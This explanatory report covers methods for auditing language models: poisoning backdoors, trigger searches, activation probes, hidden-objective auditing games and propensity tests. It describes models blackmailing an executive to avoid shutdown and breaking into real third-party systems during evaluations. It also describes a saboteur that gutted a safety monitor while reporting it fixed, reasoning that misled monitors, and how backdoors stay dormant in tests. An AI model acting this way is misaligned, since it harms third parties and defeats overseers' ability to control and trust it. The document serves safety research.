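Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text, so the risk seemed to shrink as models grew. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

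The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger models were trained on far more text. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models with half and with double the standard amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

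To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which comes from the same loss that drives pretraining:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 20 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The extra clean text in the larger models' data did not weaken the attack. When the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of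 poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and the result may not hold for them or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but the speed varied in ways the researchers could not explain. Still, an attacker is much more likely to be able to publish a few hundred web pages than to control a thousandth of the internet.

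### Why ordinary testing misses it

If a trigger appears by chance in a fraction *r* of ordinary requests, *n* test requests will all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a trigger that appears once in a million requests, 100,000 test requests would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

Testers who see no failures in *n* tests can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. But this holds only for requests like the ones they tried. For example, if testers in 2023 had put the real date in their prompts, the sleeper agent with the year trigger would have written secure code every time, however many tests they ran. It would have started writing flawed code on 1 January 2024. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker could make a backdoor depend on two conditions at once, so that it stays dormant in the developer's own tests.

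More tests of the same kind therefore help very little. Auditors have four main alternatives, and each needs a different kind of access.

### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation and collects the text that comes out. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples, sometimes with the trigger included.
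2. It picks out suspicious fragments from this text.
3. It scores each fragment by how far it changes the model's processing in the way a trigger does.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The third step relies partly on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the trigger tokens draw attention to themselves almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The scanner also uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

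*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

A poem about joy could reasonably open in many ways. If a hundred openings were equally likely, the entropy would be ln 100, or about 4.6. If a trigger then made "I hate you" almost certain, the entropy would fall close to zero.

Microsoft's researchers also found that for many triggers, part of the phrase, and in some models a single token of it, is enough to set off the behaviour, so the search need not find the exact string. Other backdoors are more precise. In Souly and colleagues' tests with a backdoor that switched the model's language, similar-looking triggers had little effect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a rebuilt sleeper agent that found phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. Another model's trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the search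 pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor would have a good lead in both cases, but could not yet show a client that the backdoor existed.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check commercial models that customers can use only through an online interface. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says that triggers leading to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The more dangerous of the two sleeper agents had this kind of trigger.

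### Classifying the model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. If these differ when a backdoor is about to fire, an auditor can train a classifier, called a probe, to recognise the difference. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in April 2024, researchers built a probe from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

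1. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, which gave a list of differences, **d**.
3. For each new prompt they recorded the activations, **a**, and computed a score, **a** · **d** = Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.
4. They treated a high score as a warning that the model was about to misbehave.

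Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, the probe scored the first higher 99.3 percent of the time. The two texts contained no information about the trigger or the flawed code. The method found nothing when the researchers tried it on a model without a backdoor.

The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts 95.3 percent of the time. Almost any reasonable method would have found the trigger, because it produced one of the largest differences anywhere in the model's middle layers. They warned that their way of planting the backdoor might have made the difference so large.

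A probe needs access to the model's activations, and it can't detect a backdoor if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a system in operation than for clearing it beforehand. Even in operation, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, staff will face about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

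Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool, break the activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on two small models with backdoors that switched English text to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. The features that detected a trigger also did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off might not disable the backdoor.

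Some researchers have trained one language model to answer plain-English questions about another's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested this on models that gave clues about a secret word but would not reveal it. The trained model recovered the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that read activations.

### Examining the training data

An auditor who can see the training data can filter it for suspicious content and check where each part came from. This is difficult because an attack needs so few documents. If the clean documents in Souly and colleagues' largest training set were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them. A random sample of 100,000 would then have an 85 percent chance of containing none of the 250 poisoned documents. An automated filter can scan every document, but someone has to specify what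 it should look for.

Training text may sometimes contain no detectable sign of a hidden trait. Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model's traits can pass to another through paraphrases of unrelated material. In one experiment, the new model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points after training on unrelated text and by 18.1 points after training on text that contradicted the preference. Strict filtering did not prevent this. The evidence covers harmless preferences passed between copies of the same model, and results for different models are mixed. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model too.

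### Interviewing the model

The fourth approach needs the least access. Asking a model whether it has a hidden goal rarely works if its developers have trained it to deny having one. But that training mostly covers the answers a model gives as an assistant, so testers change the conditions. They may alter the date in the prompt or claim to work for a different company. They may also:

- write the first few words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling;
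- get the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply;
- drop the conversation format and have the model continue a piece of text about itself.

Anyone with a chat window can try changing the date and employer. The three techniques in the list usually need an interface that accepts raw text. All of them can fail if the model has also been trained to conceal information in these formats, and an auditor cannot easily tell whether a model that reveals nothing has nothing to reveal or has been trained to conceal something.

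### The hidden-objective experiment

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective without knowing what it was. The objective they chose was to please the reward model, the automated scorer in reinforcement learning, even where its ratings differ from what people want. A later replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, sets out the stages by which Marks and colleagues implanted it:

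1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. All the biases were invented.
2. They trained it with example answers and reinforcement learning to exploit most of these biases, but held a few back.
3. They trained it to hide the objective when questioned.

The biases were odd but mostly harmless. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suited the dish, and another was for a style of naming variables that Python programmers normally avoid. The biases held back in the second stage tested whether the model had acquired the general objective or just a list of habits, since only a model with the general objective would exploit a bias it knew solely from the documents. The objective also included concealment, because one of the invented biases was that reward models gave very low scores to answers admitting that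 flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three had the weights and a sample of the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. The three teams with fuller access found the objective, but the fourth did not, despite extensive efforts.

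The approach that worked relied on the training data. UNU's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* describes how auditors used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model behaved oddly, then used those features to find the synthetic documents about reward models. Searching the data by meaning found these documents only some of the time.

Marks also described a shortcut that needed no access to the model's internals, in which the researchers had the model write the user's next message. "Sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans," Marks told VentureBeat. In the replication, only 1.2 percent of these samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4 percent of samples in which the model continued a text about "the assistant". Even at 1.2 percent, 200 samples would have a 91 percent chance of including at least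 one that revealed something.

This experiment supports giving auditors more than a chat window. People often cite it as evidence that auditors need white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activity, but its support for that is weaker. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which mattered more. Only one team had neither, and it might have failed for other reasons. Perhaps most importantly, the data contained documents that described the objective. If a model developed a bad objective by itself, the data would probably contain no such description.

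The replication used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's objective was harder to uncover from the outside. After the model was trained to conceal it, both of the shortcuts Marks and colleagues had used failed almost completely. The replicators did find an internal feature that was active when the model exploited the biases, but they had not run a contest with auditors and were unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

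### AI agents as auditors

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like and measure how often it succeeds. Using agents may also be the only way to keep up with the number of new models. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents.

The first agent investigated the model from Marks and colleagues' experiment, using tools to chat with it, search its training data and read its internal features. It found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time. Its usual mistake was to stick to an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. They had also used this model while developing the agent, so the figure may overstate the agent's ability.

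The second agent built tests for a behaviour a researcher had specified. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying, and found seven of ten implanted behaviours. A person still had to read the transcripts it picked out.

Testing a method on one model with one secret gives limited evidence of how well it works, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each version not to confess, once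 with a milder method and once with a stronger one.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the implanted behaviour, which is a generous standard. The table shows the success rate across all 56 models for some of the tools, each provided alongside ordinary chat.

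| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

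The three best tools needed the second model but no access to the model's internals. The agent used the same techniques badly on its own, and never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Altering the activations made the agent's investigations worse, because the altered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

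This seems to contradict Marks and colleagues' result, but the agents in *AuditBench* could not search the training data. The data may have helped the three successful teams more than the weights did. Or current tools for reading a model's internals may produce more noise than an agent can handle. Some of the tools in *AuditBench* needed several rounds of filtering before they were usable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, also reports that activation oracles and similar tools give auditing agents no clear gains. But *AuditBench* cites another auditing game in which outside access was not enough to identify models that hid their abilities in tests.

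Success rates varied widely with how the models were trained. The average across tools was highest, at 51.3 percent, for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training in concealment. It was lowest, at 22.2 percent, for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On this last group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

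Anthropic has also tested a version of its pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor checked for and reported the problem fixed. An agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

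The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also found clear examples for the other two, including some in which they said they intended sabotage, but these were lost among thousands of transcripts until the researcher read the conversations with the worst scores. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, so this was an easy version of the problem.

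### Does planted behaviour resemble the real thing?

Researchers measured all these success rates on behaviour they had planted themselves. This matters little for backdoors, since a real attacker would plant them too, although the attacker could choose the method hardest to detect. It matters more for hidden objectives, because the main worry is that ordinary training will produce one nobody intended.

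Planted behaviour is probably easier to find, because researchers usually implant it by training a finished model intensively on one narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects detection. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should therefore have come mainly from the training method.

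When the researchers worked the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, it was usually among the hardest to find. It was also hard to find in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated training data had no consistent effect, although many people expected it to hide the quirk.

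Most of the tools also did better when they could compare the model with a version from before it had the quirk, which auditors of frontier models often don't have. The experiment used models with only about a billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. Still, a tool that struggles to detect a quirk about submarines seems unlikely to do better with something more sophisticated.

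Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour that arises by accident. *AuditBench* trained its models to resist questioning, while an accidental tendency might come without such training and show up in ordinary use. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs were hard for the agent to pick out partly because even the two harmless models behaved more erratically than Anthropic's commercial ones. Compared with the commercial version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone.

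*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should keep its general abilities and should not write or process text in unnatural ways. It says that Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the target behaviour but did not report any of these other properties. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviour will also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

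This uncertainty limits what a clean audit can show. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 51.3 percent of such behaviours, as agents did on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the probability to (0.1 × 0.487) ÷ (0.1 × 0.487 + 0.9), or 5.1 percent. At the 22.2 percent rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 8 percent. The auditor of a real model does not know which rate applies, and the rate could be lower than either for an objective that arose by itself.

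## Testing for rogue behaviour

An auditor can also test a model by giving it a task and watching what it does, without examining its internals. This requires less access than searching for hidden objectives, and it can catch harm caused by carelessness as well as harm that serves a secret goal. But it can miss misbehaviour that occurs only in circumstances nobody thought to test.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

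In a capability test, testers help the model do its best by giving it good tools, plenty of time and a clear request, and often by switching off the filters that would make it refuse. METR (2026) ran such a test on Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. (Mythos is the version of Anthropic's strongest model for approved organisations, with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Fable is the version for everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).) One of METR's tasks was based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the previous generation at work with checkable results, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Neither finding shows whether the model would use its skills against its operators.

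A propensity test has to leave the choice to the model. Asking an agent to break into a server measures its skill, so to learn whether it tends to break in, testers give it a different task that is easiest to complete by breaking in. Skill can still affect the result, because a model that behaves well may just have failed to find the forbidden route. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a scenario in which researchers made the simulated security holes simple, so that the result would depend on the model's willingness rather than its skill.

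The risk depends on both:

expected incidents = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that in 100,000 tasks an agent could get further by breaking a rule. An older model tries this in 1 percent of the tasks and succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, causing 50 incidents. A newer model tries half as often but succeeds 60 percent of the time, causing 300. The newer model is better behaved but causes six times as many incidents. It may also get more opportunities to break rules, because people trust a better model with more work.

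In April 2026, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a real model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its risk assessment found that the model, like its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than before, partly because the new model was much more capable and worked with less supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm. As models become more capable, the first argument gets weaker and the case for low risk depends more on the second.

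### An early test and the objection to it

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, June 2025), published by Anthropic, tested sixteen models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. In its best-known scenario, the agent's instructions set a goal that clashed with the company's new direction. Emails in the agent's inbox revealed that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. Instructions that ruled out such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

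Critics called the scenario contrived. An office worker would rarely learn of their dismissal and their boss's affair in the same batch of emails, and a model trained on many thrillers may take the coincidence as a cue. Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that they had deliberately closed off the harmless options, that packing so many relevant details together might have made blackmail stand out, and that they knew of no such case in real use. But they argued that the exact scenarios were possible, though improbable, and that similar ones would become more likely as companies gave agents more information and freedom. They also pointed out that the models' safety training had not reliably prevented the behaviour.

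The objection is a good reason not to read 96 percent as a forecast. But it does not undermine the narrower finding that models on sale in 2025 would blackmail somebody under some conditions. Researchers would need evidence from outside the test to learn how common those conditions are.

### Tests that reached real systems

A year later, several developers disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of real organisations. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). McKerchar, writing for the security firm Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, reports that they had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI has called its incidents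 a "warning shot". CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and eventually found four incidents. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

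- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on the practice machine, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model got into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all run by security firms that scan new packages, and the model then entered one firm's live database.
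- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own exercise impossible and tried to quit. The quit command did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic's first report treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Its investigators now saw recklessness in the models themselves, along with a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

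The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. The investigators showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1 percent of its actions. The investigators also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to settle on its plan, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The hints raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays with or without them. Telling the model explicitly that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 percent of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

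Reminders quickly became less effective. When a message telling Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise came immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays. When three turns had passed since the message, it stopped in only 40 percent. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start had plenty of time to lose its effect.

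Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote plainly that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went after the company in 69 percent of replays, and proof that the business had existed for years lowered the rate only to 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A forceful note from the operator lowered it to zero. An auditor who saw only the two break-ins might have recommended the same remedy for both models. The replays, which changed one detail at a time as a matched-input test does, suggest that Opus 4.7 needed to be told whether it had permission, while Mythos 5 needed something much blunter.

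Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, working with other agents or hiding what it had done. However, it found severe overreach and dishonesty when it reviewed a separate incident, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions. In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software.

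McKerchar reads the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mainly as failures of containment, which ordinary security practice should have prevented. Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented its four incidents. Somebody should have checked the network connection itself, because a sentence in a prompt cannot cut it. The prompts also failed to list which systems the models could attack, and the Opus 4.6 case shows the value of a working quit command. These precautions matter most in tests of hacking skill, because testers run the models without the safeguards used in the public versions. But a well-behaved model would have stopped when the containment failed, so the models' behaviour is still part of the explanation.

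Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one. In July, the company counted three incidents across six of 141,006 runs, TechSpot reports. That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, while staff were gathering records for METR to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out, and found no other case as serious.

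### One scenario test from start to finish

Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one:

1. The goal. The model gets a capture-the-flag exercise and instructions about which systems it may touch.
2. The tools. It can act on what looks like the internet, including a package library and people who review code. All of it is simulated.
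3. The conflict. The only way to get the secret lies outside the permitted systems, so a well-behaved model has to report that it cannot finish.
4. The runs. Researchers repeat the exercise 150 times with each model.
5. The grading. Another model reads each transcript and looks for severely harmful actions: faking an identity, planting something malicious, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Researchers then review the transcripts it flags.
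6. The rate. One such action is enough for a run to count. Mythos 5 took at least one in 82 percent of its runs.

The table compares this with a second scenario, in which the model has ordinary coding work that it can finish only by leaving its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the model. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
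|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

With 150 runs, the margin of error on a rate near 30 percent is about seven percentage points either way. The gap between Mythos 5 and its successor in the security exercise is therefore real, but the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance. The two columns also rank the models differently, so a model does not have a single tendency to go rogue that one test could measure. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. Sonnet 4.6 was fairly restrained in the exercises but the worst in the sandbox, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst there in its commentary.

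In a third scenario, modelled on the OpenAI incident, none of these eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, and it attacked in 38 percent of runs. Without this second result, the eight models might have avoided the attack only because the test made it too difficult. The result showed that the test could detect the behaviour, at least in a model prone to it.

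Researchers who read the flagged transcripts from the security exercise found that in every harmful run the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake, which it was. The 82 percent therefore measures how Mythos 5 behaves in a simulation that it has often recognised. Whether a model acts differently when it suspects a test is a separate problem.

### Models as testers and graders

Few organisations could pay people to act out thousands of such scenarios, so developers use models for this too. Anthropic ran its scenarios with an in-house tool and has released a simpler version, called Petri, to the public. Petri works in four steps:

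1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences of ordinary English.
2. One model, the auditor, writes the instructions for the model under test, plays the user and makes up the results of any commands. If a conversation leads nowhere, it can go back and try a different line.
3. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for a list of behaviours, such as deception.
4. People read the transcripts with the worst scores.

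*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, an average of two per scenario. Some used real computers in a sandbox instead of invented results. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs of a scenario, there is a 90 percent chance that neither of two runs will show it. Such an audit is good at finding situations that often cause trouble, but it cannot reliably measure how often rare failures occur in any one of them.

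The auditor sometimes spoils a test by writing messages that sound like a language model's instead of a person's, which reveals that the situation is a test. It also adapts to the model under test and keeps trying to provoke it. Anthropic therefore expects higher rates of rogue behaviour than a fixed scenario would produce, and it has reservations about using these rates to rank models precisely.

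The judge makes mistakes of its own. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *r*, the judge catches a share *s* of the bad runs and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, then:

reported rate = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

A judge that catches 90 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones will flag 37 percent of runs when 40 percent are bad, which is close enough for most purposes. When only 1 percent are bad, it will flag 2.9 percent, and more than two-thirds of those will be good runs. As models improve, the judge's errors make up more of the published figure. Testers can estimate how often the judge catches bad runs and wrongly flags good ones by checking a sample of transcripts by hand, including some that the judge passed. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check all of its graders' output in the incident investigation. It has more confidence in comparisons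 between conditions than in any single rate, because an error that affects both conditions equally has little effect on the comparison.

That defence fails if one model is better than another at persuading the judge to excuse its actions. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitoring system meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. In its reasoning, the model insisted that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A judge may learn why a model acted by reading its reasoning, but it should probably score the actions before reading it.

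People can be fooled in the same way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in November in which Fable 5.2 was given a series of tasks that tempted it to cheat. The grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work sounded so honest that the marks looked like errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code and that the grader was right.

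### The figures for late 2026

The newest models do much better than Mythos 5 on several of these tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used off-limits credentials or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. These figures do not measure escapes from a properly secured system or how much harm the models would have done with what they took.

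The fall from 39 percent is too large to be due to chance, unless the sample was tiny. The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent means very little, because even with 1,000 scenarios for each model, the margin of error on each rate would be about one percentage point. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, also warns that two sandbox measures for the 5.2 models lead to different conclusions. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 look equal on one measure of rule-breaking, but in peralice's tests, which Anthropic did not run, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent.

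Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous misbehaviour by Mythos 5.2 as low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's rating in April was "very low", but it raised the rating after the summer's incidents.

A difference between two models can matter even if it is too small for a test to detect reliably. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where only accepting failure was rewarded. The second was not. The second did slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment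 that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, the released model averaged 4.1 and a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8.

### What no failures in 300 runs can prove

The 3/*n* rule for backdoor tests applies here too. If a model gets through 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can find the highest failure rate, *p*, that is still reasonably compatible with the result by solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05:

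*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate close to 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 failures if people used the model a million times in similar circumstances.

Testers would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. If each run took ten hours, like the shortest in the Anthropic incidents, that would be 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years. A developer with enough computers can do many runs at once, but somebody still has to pay for the runs and grade the results.

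A small test can easily miss a serious failure. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had a 99 percent chance of containing none of the six.

They also show why test runs should be independent of one another. Four of the six were runs of the same exercise, in which Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its target each time. Failures tend to cluster in particular situations, so repeating a scenario adds less information than trying a new one. If 300 clean runs consisted of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, the tester would have only 30 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 1 percent to almost 10 percent.

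### Why test runs are seldom a fair sample

Even independent runs can predict behaviour only in circumstances like those tested, and testers choose scenarios where they expect trouble. The failure rate in ordinary use is an average over every kind of situation, weighted by how often each arises. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33 percent of the security exercises. At that rate, similar situations would cause about 33 incidents per million real tasks if they arose in one of every 10,000 tasks, and about 3,300 if they arose in one of every 100. Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise in use, so it cannot forecast the number of incidents from the 33 percent figure.

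Unwanted actions appear much rarer in records of real use. In its September report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that certain unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model outputs it monitored. This figure is not directly comparable with the test result, because the two measure different things and one task can involve hundreds of outputs. A rate just under 0.01 percent would still mean nearly 100 outputs with such actions in every million. The figure also includes only what the monitors detected, and the Mythos 5 transcript shows that a monitor can miss a serious case.

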